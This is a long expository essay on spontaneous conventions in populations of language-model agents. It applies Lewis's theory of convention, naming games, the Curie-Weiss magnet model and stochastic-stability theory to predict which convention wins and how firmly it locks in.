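# Spontaneous Conventions in Populations of AI Agents: What Symmetry Breaking Predicts and When a Designer Must Choose

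## Coordination games, conventions and two ways to break a symmetry

A convention is a regular way of acting that each member of a group follows because the others do, even though another way would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. Groups of AI agents can also form conventions without anyone telling them which one to form. Physicists describe similar events as spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system whose rules favour no option settles into one of several equivalent states. It isn't obvious that this account can predict which option will win, rather than only that one will.

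In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of one language model (a program that continues a text by assigning probabilities to what comes next) play a matching game. At each step, a simulation picks two copies at random, and each names a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both copies gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. The prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a population, and no payoff depends on agreement across the group. Yet every copy in a group ended up naming the same letter.

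Two copies gain a lot here by matching, and it doesn't matter which letter they match on. If they guess at random among ten letters, they match one time in ten and each lose an average of 35 points a round. If they always match, they each gain 100 points a round.

### The game and its equilibria

With the list reduced to two letters, Q and M, the game fits in a small table. Each cell gives the first player's points, then the second player's.

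| | Partner names Q | Partner names M |
|---|---|---|
| **Player names Q** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| **Player names M** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

Swapping M and Q throughout the table reorders the rows and columns but gives the same numbers. This makes the game a symmetric coordination game, meaning that the players gain by matching and relabeling the options doesn't change the payoffs.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If both players name Q, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switched alone to M would drop from 100 points to −50. Both naming M is also an equilibrium for the same reason, and it gives each player the same 100 points. The payoffs therefore give players a reason to match, but no reason to prefer Q or M.

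(Strictly, there is a third equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin. It pays only 25 points on average, and it is fragile. If the partner names Q with probability p, naming Q earns 150p − 50 on average and naming M earns 100 − 150p, so Q is the better answer as soon as p exceeds one half. Any small drift away from an even split gives a points-maximising player a reason to push it further.)

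### Lewis's account of convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on games like this one. He wanted to explain why words seem to get their meanings by convention when people could hardly have agreed on the first words by talking. He argued that a convention needs only a recurring coordination problem and people who expect each other to keep solving it the same way, not an agreement.

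*Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes this as arguably the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's full definition, which has five clauses. Put informally, a regularity R is a convention in a population that keeps meeting some situation when:

1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow R;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about how people's actions combine;
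4. everyone wants any last holdout to follow R, given that all the rest do;
5. there is some rival regularity, incompatible with R, about which everyone would feel the same way if nearly everyone followed that one instead.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on upwards.

The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary, meaning that a different one could have done the same job. Clauses two and four make it self-enforcing, because past conformity leads people to expect more of it, and that expectation gives each of them a reason to conform. Lewis called the result a "metastable self-perpetuating" system. In the letter game, if an agent's 23 peers all say Q, it scores 150 points less each time it says M than it would by saying Q.

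Arbitrary does not have to mean exactly equal. Lewis allowed that one option might be somewhat better than another, so long as everyone would still go along with either. He discusses traffic police in this connection. Fines for driving on the left give drivers an extra reason to keep right, but if everyone else drove on the left, a sensible driver would too, fines or no fines. A modest tilt in the payoffs leaves both equilibria standing. (It may still have a great deal to do with which of them a population reaches.)

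To explain how people first settle on the same option, Lewis borrowed an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose experimental subjects did much better than chance at matching the choices of strangers they could not talk to. They chose whichever option stood out, even if it stood out for being bad. Once people have coordinated, they follow precedent, because last time's solution now stands out. Both ideas matter for AI agents, because an option that stands out to every member of a group has an initial advantage that is not reflected in the payoffs.

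Critics have disputed nearly every clause, and two of the objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bear on machines. Tyler Burge argued that people who follow a convention need not know that any alternative exists. For him, a convention is arbitrary because it arose through historical accident rather than through a biological, psychological or sociological law. More recently, Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have treated arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends in part on how likely an outcome was to emerge. On this view, a letter that would have won in any rerun is a less arbitrary convention than one that won by luck, even if the two populations look identical afterwards.

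The common-knowledge requirement fits language-model agents badly, because the prompt in the letter game does not tell them that there is a group. The experiments require only the weaker definition from the start of this section, that each agent makes a choice because the others make it, and that a different choice would also have worked.

### What an agent is, and how the naming game works

In the letter game, an agent is just a prompt, a short memory and a randomly sampled answer. The prompt sets out the rules and payoffs. The memory lists the agent's letter, its partner's letter and the points from each of the agent's last five rounds, plus a running score. The text ends with the question of which letter Player 1 should pick. The model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the program draws one at a sampling temperature of 0.5. Temperature sets how random the draw is; at zero,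 the program always takes the most likely answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every round, so that no letter had an advantage from being listed first. They also asked for the letter before the reasons, so that the written reasoning could not influence the choice.

All 24 copies run on the same model, so they differ only in what has happened to them. This lets Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, treat an agent as a lookup table that gives the probability of each word for each possible state of the memory. They read those probabilities off the model once, store them, and simulate large populations without querying the model again.

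The letter game derives from an older model called the naming game, which leaves less for the agents to decide. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version. Every agent starts with an empty word list. At each step, the simulation draws a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker utters a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, the round succeeds and both agents delete all other words from their lists. If not, the listener adds the word to its list.

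Suppose the speaker's list holds Q and M, the listener's holds only F, and the speaker says M. The round fails, and the listener adds M to its list. If a later speaker says M to this listener, the round succeeds and both keep only M. When a whole population follows these rules, the lists first grow. Then, over a longer stage, successful rounds make the lists overlap. Finally, the population quickly settles on a single word.

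Nothing in those rules refers to any particular word, so no word has an advantage over another. In the language-model version, both agents answer at once, the pool of words is fixed, and a memory of recent rounds replaces the open-ended list. The most consequential change is that a sampled answer replaces the keep-or-delete rule. The old rule treats all words alike by design, but whether a language model does so has to be tested.

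### A magnet, cooled twice

In an idealised magnet, each of a great many atoms points up or down, and neighbours tend to point the same way. While the magnet is hot, thermal motion keeps about half the atoms pointing each way. If up counts as +1 and down as −1, the population average, m, is near 0.

When the magnet cools below a certain temperature with no outside field, most of its atoms come to point the same way, and m moves towards +1 or −1. The physical laws are the same for both directions, so chance imbalances during the cooling determine which one results. Over many repetitions, it is up about half the time. This process, in which symmetric laws produce an asymmetric outcome on each run, is called spontaneous symmetry breaking.

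If the same magnet cools inside a weak field that points up, it ends up pointing up nearly every time. This is explicit symmetry breaking, where something in the set-up favours one option from the start. The weak field alone would barely tilt the atoms, but their tendency to line up with their neighbours turns that slight tilt into near-total alignment (the mathematics is in the next section).

An observer who sees only one cooled magnet, pointing up, cannot tell whether a field or chance set its direction. Repeated coolings provide evidence, because with no field the probability that ten all end in the same direction is 1 in 512.

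In a population of agents, the "field" might come from the payoffs, the wording of the instructions or the agents themselves. It is easy to remove from the payoffs, and the letter game does so, but the other two sources remain possible.

The magnet also helps to pull apart some questions that tend to run together:

- Does a convention form at all? One run goes a long way towards answering this. Either nearly all pairs end up matching or they don't.
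- Which convention forms? This takes many runs from a blank start and a count of the winners.
- How predictable is the winner? Here the count needs a comparison with what an observer could have known beforehand, such as which letter a lone agent with an empty memory tends to name.
- How hard is the convention to reverse? That takes a different experiment, one that starts from full agreement and then disturbs it.

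Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, a magnet cooled without an external field is certain to become magnetized in some direction, but that direction can't be predicted and is hard to change afterward.

### Testing an agent for symmetry

Equal payoffs are a property of the game. Whether the agents treat the labels alike is a separate matter, and one that an experimenter can check directly. Take a memory h and let h′ be the same memory with every Q changed to M and every M to Q. Write P(M | h) for the probability that the agent answers M given h. The agent is symmetric if

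P(M | h) = P(Q | h′) for every memory h.

The condition means that swapping every label in the memory also swaps the answer probabilities. An empty memory has no labels to swap, so in that case the condition only requires a fifty-fifty first choice. Checking that case is not enough, because the condition must also hold for the many other possible memories.

Flint Ashery and colleagues published enough of the probabilities for one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to run the test on a few memories. For a symmetric agent, the last two columns would agree, up to sampling error.

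| Memory before the swap | Chance of M | Chance of Q after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.508 | 0.492 |
| Named Q, partner named M | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| Named M, partner named Q; then named Q, partner named M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Both named M; then named M, partner named Q | 0.159 | 0.064 |

With an empty memory the agent passes the test, since the small gap is within what chance would produce in 10,000 samples. After two failed rounds it fails badly. If its partner last named M, it chooses M 85% of the time, but when the letters are exchanged it chooses Q only 45% of the time. The direction of the bias also varies, slightly favouring Q after a single failure. Testing only the agent's first choice would have missed these biases.

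Other work suggests that label effects are common. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss models were consistently biased towards particular action letters, which partly explains why they missed moves with higher payoffs. If a letter bias can lead an agent to choose a lower payoff, it should have more influence in a game where both letters have the same payoff.

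Experimenters know about this problem but handle it unevenly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws one of six letter pairs at random for each trial and changes the order of the options from round to round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses A and B in a fixed order throughout its main experiment and lists the missing label swap as an "unresolved robustness question". Random labels work well for measuring an average over many trials, such as a rate of cooperation. They help less in studying conventions, because a population that is settling on a letter has to keep the same letters for the whole run, and any bias toward one of them acts throughout.

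A remedy that suits populations is to run the experiment in both codings and compare the results. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) places agents on a grid, where each answers "yes" or "no" after seeing its neighbours' answers. In half of the runs the two words are swapped, both in the prompts and in the recording of replies. If the group keeps ending in whichever state is called "yes", the agents are following the word.

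Checking every possible memory is feasible only in small games. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories, plus 341 shorter ones from the early rounds. With ten letters, there are ten billion full memories.

Suppose every agent passes this test for symmetry, all memories start empty, and neither the pairing nor the order of the list depends on the letters. Swapping Q and M throughout any run that ends with everyone on Q gives a run that ends with everyone on M. The two runs are equally probable because each answer in one is as probable as the corresponding answer in the other. Q and M are therefore equally likely to win. If one wins more often over many runs than chance would explain, something in the agents or the set-up is asymmetric, even if the payoffs and first choices look even.

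For the model in the table, M won all 40 runs. If the agents were symmetric, either letter would win all 40 only about once in 550 billion attempts. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the general move to consensus as symmetry breaking because the population converges on one of many possible names. That description fits the game, whose payoffs are symmetric, but the agents in this two-letter case are not symmetric, so the symmetry breaking is explicit.

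## What the physics of magnets predicts about a population of agents

The Curie-Weiss model, the simplest model of a magnet, has only a few numbers, each with a counterpart in a population of agents. It is a mean-field model, in which every atom responds to the average of the whole magnet rather than to its neighbours. For agents choosing between two options, scored +1 and −1, the corresponding average is their mean score, m.

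### One equation for the whole population

At each step, the model picks one agent at random and has it choose again. Two influences act on the choice. Conformity, J, multiplies the population average, so a larger majority pulls harder. The field, h, is a constant lean towards +1, or towards −1 if h is negative. (In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the subject, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) give the status quo as an example of an option that has such an advantage.) The agent picks +1 with probability

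P(+1) = (1 + tanh(β(Jm + h))) / 2.

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1 and equals zero at zero, so an agent with no majority to follow and no lean is equally likely to choose either option. β is one divided by the noise. At β = 0 every choice is 50/50, and at very large β the agent almost always chooses the option that matches the sign of Jm + h.

Language models can follow this curve quite closely. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) showed a model a list of the other agents in a group of 50, with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The formula with h = 0 fitted nine of the ten models they tried, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo. The field was zero partly because they swapped the two opinion names at random between steps to cancel any preference for a name. This worked for the letters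 k and z, but with "yes" and "no" the preference was too strong for swapping to restore the curve.

An agent that follows the formula makes an average choice of tanh(β(Jm + h)). The population stops drifting when new choices have the same average as the existing ones, so its steady states solve

m = tanh(β(Jm + h)).

This equation also appears in economics. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) models people who want to conform and whose choices follow a logistic curve, which is the curve in this equation written in different notation. It finds several self-consistent averages once the social influence passes a threshold.

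Suppose h = 0 and 60% of agents are on +1, so that m = 0.2. If βJ = 0.8, the next agent picks +1 with probability 0.58, which is less than the current share of 0.6, so the majority shrinks. If βJ = 1.5, the probability is 0.65 and the majority grows. Because tanh(x) is close to x when x is small, new choices average about βJm when m is small. A slight imbalance therefore dies out if βJ is below the threshold of 1 and grows if it is above.

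The growth stops where the curve flattens. At βJ = 1.5, this happens at m = ±0.86, with 93% of agents on one option. Just above the threshold, the two steady states are close to zero, at roughly ±√(3(βJ − 1)), so order increases gradually as conformity rises.

Order in this sense is weaker than the unanimity of the letter game. Near full agreement, each agent dissents with probability about e^(−2βJ), so N agents include about Ne^(−2βJ) dissenters. That number falls below one when βJ exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is also the condition De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. This threshold is 1.6 for 24 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In the model, 24 agents at βJ = 1.5 all agree only about 18% of the time.

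When h = 0, the formula is symmetric between +1 and −1, so a population that starts evenly split is equally likely to end in either ordered state, as with a magnet cooled outside any field. The theory predicts that most agents will agree and that chance will determine which option they agree on.

### How a small bias loads the lottery

If m starts at exactly zero and follows the average behaviour, any positive bias h always wins, however small. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) obtains this result for debates in which all agents answer at once. It then adds a random term of order 1/√N, because chance imbalances in a finite group can point the other way. How often the bias wins depends on its size relative to those imbalances.

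Suppose each agent's first choice is a fair coin toss. The starting average m₀ then has mean zero and variance 1/N. Let one unit of time be N updates, so that each agent chooses once on average. While m is small, tanh(x) ≈ x, and m changes on average at the rate

(βJ − 1)m + βh.

Chance keeps acting after the start as well. Near an even split, half of all updates leave the agent where it was, and the rest move m up or down by 2/N. This adds a variance of 2/N² per update, or 2/N per unit of time. Writing a for βJ − 1, the average drift and the noise together give

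dm = (am + βh) dt + √(2/N) dW,

where dW stands for the increments of standard random noise. The solution is

m(t) = e^(at) × [m₀ + (βh/a)(1 − e^(−at)) + √(2/N) ∫ e^(−as) dW(s)],

with the integral running from 0 to t. The factor in front only makes the imbalance larger. As time passes, the bracket settles down to a fixed random number, and the sign of that number decides which option wins. Later noise counts for less, because of the factor e^(−as). At βJ = 1.5, a chance imbalance that arises after each agent has chosen four times has about 14% of the weight of one at the start.

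The bracket has a mean of βh/a. The start contributes 1/N to its variance and the later noise contributes 1/(aN), which add up to βJ/(N(βJ − 1)). Since the bracket is approximately normal, the chance that it is positive is Φ of its mean divided by its standard deviation, where Φ is the normal distribution function:

P(favoured option wins) ≈ Φ( βh √( N / (βJ(βJ − 1)) ) ).

As an illustration, take βJ = 1.5 and a lean of h = 0.01J. These values are chosen for convenience and do not come from any language model.

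| Number of agents | Chance that the favoured option wins |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |

The agents are the same in every row. When an agent sees an even split, it picks the favoured option 50.7% of the time. This bias barely affects the results in a group of 24 but nearly determines them in a group of 10,000. The effect depends only on the product h√N, so a bias one tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many agents to have the same effect.

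A similar formula appears in biologists' models of how a cell commits to one of two fates. In *Sensitivity of asymmetric rate-dependent critical systems to initial conditions*, Nené, Rivington and Zaikin (2018) studied an equation whose single resting state splits into two as a parameter rises, with a small constant push towards one of them. The share of runs that reach the favoured state follows the error function (Φ in another notation) of the push divided by the noise. This share is larger when the parameter rises more slowly. For the same reason, a population whose conformity builds up gradually, say as its agents' memories fill, might follow its bias more often than the table suggests.

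The figures also depend on other details. If all agents update at once instead of one at a time, the same calculation gives 0.76 rather than 0.71 at N = 1,000. At N = 24, the chance imbalances are large enough that tanh(x) ≈ x is only a rough approximation. The table also holds βJ fixed as the group grows, but De Marzo and colleagues found that for most of their models the pull of the majority weakened in larger groups. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) proposes a different scaling law for naming games, under which chance also matters less in larger populations.

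### Why the winner stays

Once a population has settled near m = 0.86, it can reach the other state only through a run of unlikely choices that carries it back past an even split. The standard way to measure how unlikely this is uses a free energy for each value of m:

f(m) = −Jm²/2 − hm + I(m)/β.

The first term is lower when agents match one another, and the second is lower when they follow the field. The third accounts for the number of ways to arrange the agents, which is far greater near an even split, where I(m) is smallest. Above the threshold and with a weak field, f has two valleys, one near each ordered state, with a hill between them.

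The average time to cross from one valley to the other grows like e^(βNΔf), where Δf is the height of the hill above the starting valley. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) sets out this result. At βJ = 1.5 with no field, βΔf is 0.115, so every 20 additional agents multiply the escape time by about ten. The exponential factor is 16 for 24 agents, about 100,000 for 100 and 10⁵⁰ for 1,000. At this level of conformity, an observer could well see the convention flip in a population of 24 agents, but would never see it flip in a population of 1,000.

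This kind of lock-in can occur even when agents differ or some pairs are not connected. den Hollander and Jovanovski also treat the case where each pair of agents is connected with probability p. The effective strength of conformity falls from J to pJ, but the escape time still grows exponentially. Bovier, den Hollander and Marello (2021), in *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder*, let the coupling strength vary from atom to atom and again found long-lived states whenever the noise and the opposing field are both below thresholds.

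An opposing field can remove the old state altogether. Suppose the population is on +1 and h becomes negative. The old state survives as long as the population corrects small dips in m, which requires the slope of the tanh curve at that point to be below 1:

βJ(1 − m²) < 1.

*Sharp asymptotics for metastability in the random field Curie-Weiss model* (2008) gives a more general version, in which each atom has its own field. Here the condition fails when m has fallen to √(1 − 1/(βJ)), which is 0.58 at βJ = 1.5. Putting that value into the mean-field equation gives the size of the field that does it:

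h_c = J√(1 − 1/(βJ)) − (1/β) artanh(√(1 − 1/(βJ))).

At βJ = 1.5, this threshold is about 0.14J. As an opposing field slowly grows, m falls gradually from 0.86 to 0.58, then jumps to about −0.92. If the field then disappears, m settles at −0.86 and does not return to 0.86. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

So in a group of 10,000, a lean of 0.01J is enough to pick the winner 96% of the time from a blank start. If the group has already settled on the other option, though, overturning it quickly takes an opposing lean about fourteen times as strong. At βJ = 3 the threshold is higher still, at 0.43J. (These figures are for a pressure on every agent. Planting a few agents who never change their choice is a different intervention.)

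### Why physicists insist on an infinite population

With h = 0, a finite population that follows these rules always leaves its current convention eventually. Over a long enough time it spends as long near +1 as near −1, so its m averages zero and, in the strict sense, it has not broken the symmetry.

A small field changes this in a way that depends on N. Call the steady state m* (0.86 in the example). In the long run, the model gives the favoured and unfavoured states weights in the ratio e^(βhNm*) to e^(−βhNm*), so for a large population and a small field the long-run average of m is approximately

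m* tanh(βhNm*).

If N stays fixed while h shrinks to zero, the average goes to zero. If N goes to infinity first, with h small but positive, the average goes to m* and stays there when h is then reduced to zero. Physicists use this second order of limits to define spontaneous symmetry breaking. The sign of the vanishing field fixes the direction, as *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (2022) explains, while taking h to zero first yields a symmetric mixture of the two states. The field can even shrink while the population grows, provided that it shrinks a little more slowly than the population grows, according to *Ordering in statistical systems on the way to the thermodynamic limit* (2025). In the formula above, this means that hN must keep growing.

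*An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) illustrates this with a pencil balanced on a blunt tip. If the pencil is perfectly upright, it stays up no matter how much it is sharpened. But an infinitely sharp pencil falls at the slightest lean, in the direction it was leaning.

The same lecture notes put the disturbance needed to single out one state at only about 1/N, whereas the winning-probability formula requires a lean of about 1/√N. The figures differ because the first applies to the long-run odds and the second to which option the population settles on first. At N = 1,000 and h = 0.01J, the long-run odds favour the preferred option by more than a hundred billion to one, but 29% of runs first settle on the other option and would take something like 10⁴⁴ units of time to leave it. Anyone who wants to know which convention a new population will adopt therefore needs the first-winner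 probability, since no deployment will last long enough to reach the long-run average.

This link between the limits and waiting times is familiar in physics. *Emergent electrostatics in planar XY spin models* (2024) connects the jump in magnetisation at h = 0 to the time that a simulated magnet takes to change direction, which diverges as the system grows. In practice, a fairly small system may approximate the infinite limit. *Criteria for the absence of quantum fluctuations after spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2014) puts the required size at about 100 to 10,000 particles for the quantum systems it studies, and applies the term "spontaneous symmetry breaking" to finite systems. The term can reasonably be applied to a population of agents if the convention outlasts any realistic period of observation and repeated runs from a blank start split evenly between the options. Many debates between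 language models involve only three to ten agents, and at that size, as Okawa notes, the sharp threshold at βJ = 1 becomes a gradual change.

### When payoff can play the part of energy

A magnet moves towards low energy, but agents move towards high payoffs in the same way only if they follow particular rules of choice.

One such rule is log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume studied in the 1990s. One player at a time revises its choice, picking each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), where the payoff depends on the others' current choices. In a potential game, a single function (the potential) changes by exactly the amount that a player gains or loses by switching alone. When players in such a game follow log-linear learning, each combination of choices occurs in the long run with a probability proportional to e^(β × potential), so the negative of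 the potential corresponds to energy.

The letter game from the previous section is an example, since both partners always receive the same points. Score M as +1 and Q as −1. With that game's payoffs, naming M earns on average 150m points more than naming Q. Log-linear learning therefore gives

P(M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−150βm)) = (1 + tanh(75βm)) / 2.

This is the magnet's formula with J = 75 points and h = 0. If a match on M were worth 103 points instead of 100, the same steps would give h = 0.75 points, almost the same as the lean of 0.01J in the earlier illustration. *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games* (Konno and Ioannides, 2018) applies this type of rule to players who interact only with neighbours, and compares the exact solution with the mean-field one.

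A language model may not respond to points in this way. De Marzo and colleagues measured S-shaped curves using a prompt that offered no payoffs, so points could not have produced the conformity. A bias towards a letter likewise acts as a field even when no payoff favours that letter. An experimenter therefore has to estimate J and h from the model's behaviour rather than from the payoff table.

A designer who lowers a language model's sampling temperature also cannot assume that β rises in proportion. Okawa treats sampling temperature as the magnet's temperature T, and in those experiments low temperatures turned weak biases into near-unanimous agreement, while high temperatures prevented it. But De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change in their curves between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. Their prompts gave the agents random names, so some of the randomness may have come from the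 prompt rather than from sampling.

### Memory, networks and states that nobody leaves

The free-energy calculation relies on detailed balance, which means that in the long run every change happens as often as its reverse. The Curie-Weiss model has this property when atoms update by the formula at the start of this section, as *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (2011) confirms.

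Agents with a memory generally do not satisfy detailed balance, the condition that, in equilibrium, each change happens as often as its reverse. Take an agent that remembers the last two letters it saw, oldest first. If its memory is (Q, Q) and it sees M, the memory becomes (Q, M). It can't go straight back to (Q, Q), because the next memory must start with M. A population of such agents may still take exponentially long to abandon a convention, but the free-energy formula no longer gives the rate at which this happens, so the rate has to be measured.

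Full agreement can also be more final than anything in the magnet. In the Curie-Weiss model, an agent surrounded by unanimous peers still dissents occasionally. In the standard naming game, once every agent's list holds the same single word, no rule can bring back another. Language models come close to this if they almost always answer M when their memory contains only M. If the sampling procedure also discards the unlikely answers, the population never leaves that state. The argument about infinite populations does not apply here, because even 24 agents make a permanent choice. If the agents treat the labels alike, though, each label is still equally likely to be chosen.

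The mean-field assumption also simplifies, because agents on a network see only their neighbours. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studied how language-model agents with memories of 2, 5 or 10 rounds form conventions on two types of network. Half of the runs had narrowed to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single convention by round 400. Populations like these can stay split between local conventions, and a single number m cannot describe that split.

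*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the magnet model to a harder test, using groups of 32 language-model agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds about mathematics problems or political statements. Some connections were friendly and some unfriendly, and each agent had its own persona, which acted as a field. A version of the model in which agents respond only to the group average predicted the agents' next opinions with about 54% to 74% accuracy, depending on the language model and the type of question, where guessing would score 50%. A version with the actual connections but a single strength of influence sometimes did no better than guessing. Giving friendly and unfriendly connections separate strengths raised accuracy to between 75% and 86%. Accuracy was still about 80% for mixed groups of 64 agents running on the newer models GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

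These agents were answering questions on which they could have real preferences, so the setting is not a symmetric coordination game. Even so, when El and colleagues repeated a run with the same personas, connections and question, the group often followed a different type of path. The fitted model reproduced the mix of outcomes across many groups to within about five percentage points on average, but random sampling limited how well anyone could predict a particular group.

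## Game-theoretic and economic models of lock-in

Lock-in means that a choice persists because many others have already made it. In the magnet model, it results from conformity and noise. Other researchers have derived it from rules about how agents learn words, reply to one another or buy products. These rules lead to different predictions about which option wins and what it takes to leave it.

### The minimal naming game

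In early versions of the naming game, each agent kept a score for every word it knew. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, 2006) removed the scores. The result is the standard version described earlier, in which each agent keeps only a list of words (its inventory), adds any new word it hears, and deletes all but the matching word after a success.

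A population of N = 1,000 agents first invents about 500 words, because an agent is as likely to hear a word first as to speak first. Most rounds then fail, and the words spread. The chance of success in round t is only about 3t/N², which is 3% after 10,000 rounds. Inventories grow until the population stores on the order of N^1.5 words, or √N per agent. Finally, one word becomes more common than the others. Each success with it deletes several of the other words, so they disappear quickly.

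The whole process takes on the order of N^1.5 rounds, so doubling the population multiplies the number of rounds by about 2.8. The final collapse takes about N^1.25 rounds, so it looks more abrupt in larger populations. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that consensus from empty inventories cannot come much faster than the simulations suggest. The last stage, when only two words remain, is far quicker. Foxall's result implies that each agent in a large population then speaks at most about 3.1 ln N times before the population agrees on one word, or about 22 times if N is 1,000.

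The agents are certain to reach consensus eventually. From any state, the probability is at least some p > 0 that one agent speaks twice to each of the others and uses the same word every time, which leaves everyone with only that word. The chance of avoiding consensus through k successive runs of that many conversations is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

A word's spelling gives it no advantage, but its age does. In 100,000 simulated runs with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, found that a word's chance of winning fell exponentially with the round of its invention, with a time constant of about 150 rounds. On that curve, words from the first 150 rounds win 63% of the time, although they make up only about a quarter of the words ever invented. An observer who had not seen the early rounds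 would still have to give every word the same odds. In the letter game all the names are on offer from the start, which removes this particular head start. (Flint and colleagues use the naming game with two words and a fixed individual bias as a baseline for language-model populations.)

With two words, A and B, the result depends on who is ahead. Let n_A and n_B be the shares of agents who know only A or only B, and n_AB the share who know both. Subtracting the rate equation for B from the one for A gives

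d(n_A − n_B)/dt = n_AB (n_A − n_B).

Any lead therefore grows on average as long as some agents know both words. This model has no equivalent of the magnet's threshold, below which majorities fade. Chance can still reverse a small lead in a finite population. Baronchelli and colleagues also apply the equations to two populations that have settled on different words and then merge. The merged population usually adopts the larger group's word, and does so more reliably as the total number of agents grows.

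These results depend on who can talk to whom and on the deletion rule. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) reports that N agents in a line, each talking only to its neighbours, need on the order of N³ rounds to reach agreement, so doubling the population multiplies the number of rounds by about eight. If agents do not always delete their other words after a success, rival words can coexist indefinitely.

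### Best replies, errors and the long run

Economists usually start from payoffs instead. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which the strategy that currently earns more spreads, while agents occasionally pick a strategy by mistake. In a related model that H. Peyton Young published the same year, agents see only a random sample of recent plays and choose the best reply to it, which is closer to the situation of a language-model agent with a short memory.

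Without errors, such a population settles on one convention and stays there. With errors it can always leave, so over an endless run it spends some share of its time in each convention. A convention is stochastically stable if that share does not vanish as the error rate goes to zero. In these models, as errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes more agents erring together to dislodge.

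To find those numbers for the letter game, let a match on M pay each player a and a match on Q pay each player b. In a mismatch, the player who named M gets c and the one who named Q gets d. Naming M is the better reply when the share of others naming M exceeds

q* = (b − c) / (a − d + b − c).

An option is risk dominant if it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. M is risk dominant when q* is below one half. Mailath and colleagues showed that, in a large enough population, the risk-dominant convention is selected in the long run.

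In the letter game, q* is exactly one half, so neither letter is risk dominant. A group of 24 needs at least 12 simultaneous errors to leave either convention, so the theory does not select between them.

Suppose all 24 agents name Q, and each errs with probability 0.05 in every round. The chance that 12 or more err in the same round is

Σ (k = 12 to 24) C(24, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(24−k) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

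or about 4 in 10 billion. On average, some 2.7 billion rounds would pass before this happened once, and even then an even split could tip back to Q. For 50 or more errors among 100 agents, the chance is about 7 in 10³⁸.

If a match on M instead earns 120 points, q* falls to 0.47, and the group needs 11 errors to leave Q but 13 to leave M. At the same error rate, 11 or more errors are about 370 times as likely in a given round as 13 or more, so in the long run the group spends nearly all its time on M. A group that starts on Q would still take about 150 million rounds to leave it. With the three-point bonus from the previous section, both counts would stay at 12, and the theory would again select neither letter.

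In the letter game, the letter with the higher payoff for a match is also the risk-dominant one, because a mismatch gives an agent the same payoff whichever letter it named. In other games, the risk-dominant option can differ from the one with the higher payoff for a match. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives an example in which matching on A pays 3 and matching on B pays 4, while in a mismatch the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets nothing. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose A or B, A earns 2.5 on average and B earns 2, so A is risk-dominant. The long-run prediction is A, although everyone would be better off on B.

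That prediction depends on errors being equally likely in both conventions. In this example, with 101 agents and q* = 2/5, moving from B to A takes 40 errors and moving back takes 60. Weidenholzer uses these numbers to explain an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman. If agents err with probability ε when everyone is on A but only ε² when everyone is on B, the 40 errors needed to leave B are as improbable as 80 errors with probability ε. That is more than the 60 needed to leave A, so B becomes the long-run convention.

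The objection carries over to language models, whose errors may lean towards one label. Suppose the payoffs are equal, but agents slip from Q to M 5% of the time and from M to Q only 1% of the time. Twelve or more slips in one round are then about 150 million times as likely in the direction of M. (Strictly, both conventions would remain stochastically stable if the two error rates shrank in proportion, because the ratio would stay finite. The definition says little about the long run at any actual error rate.)

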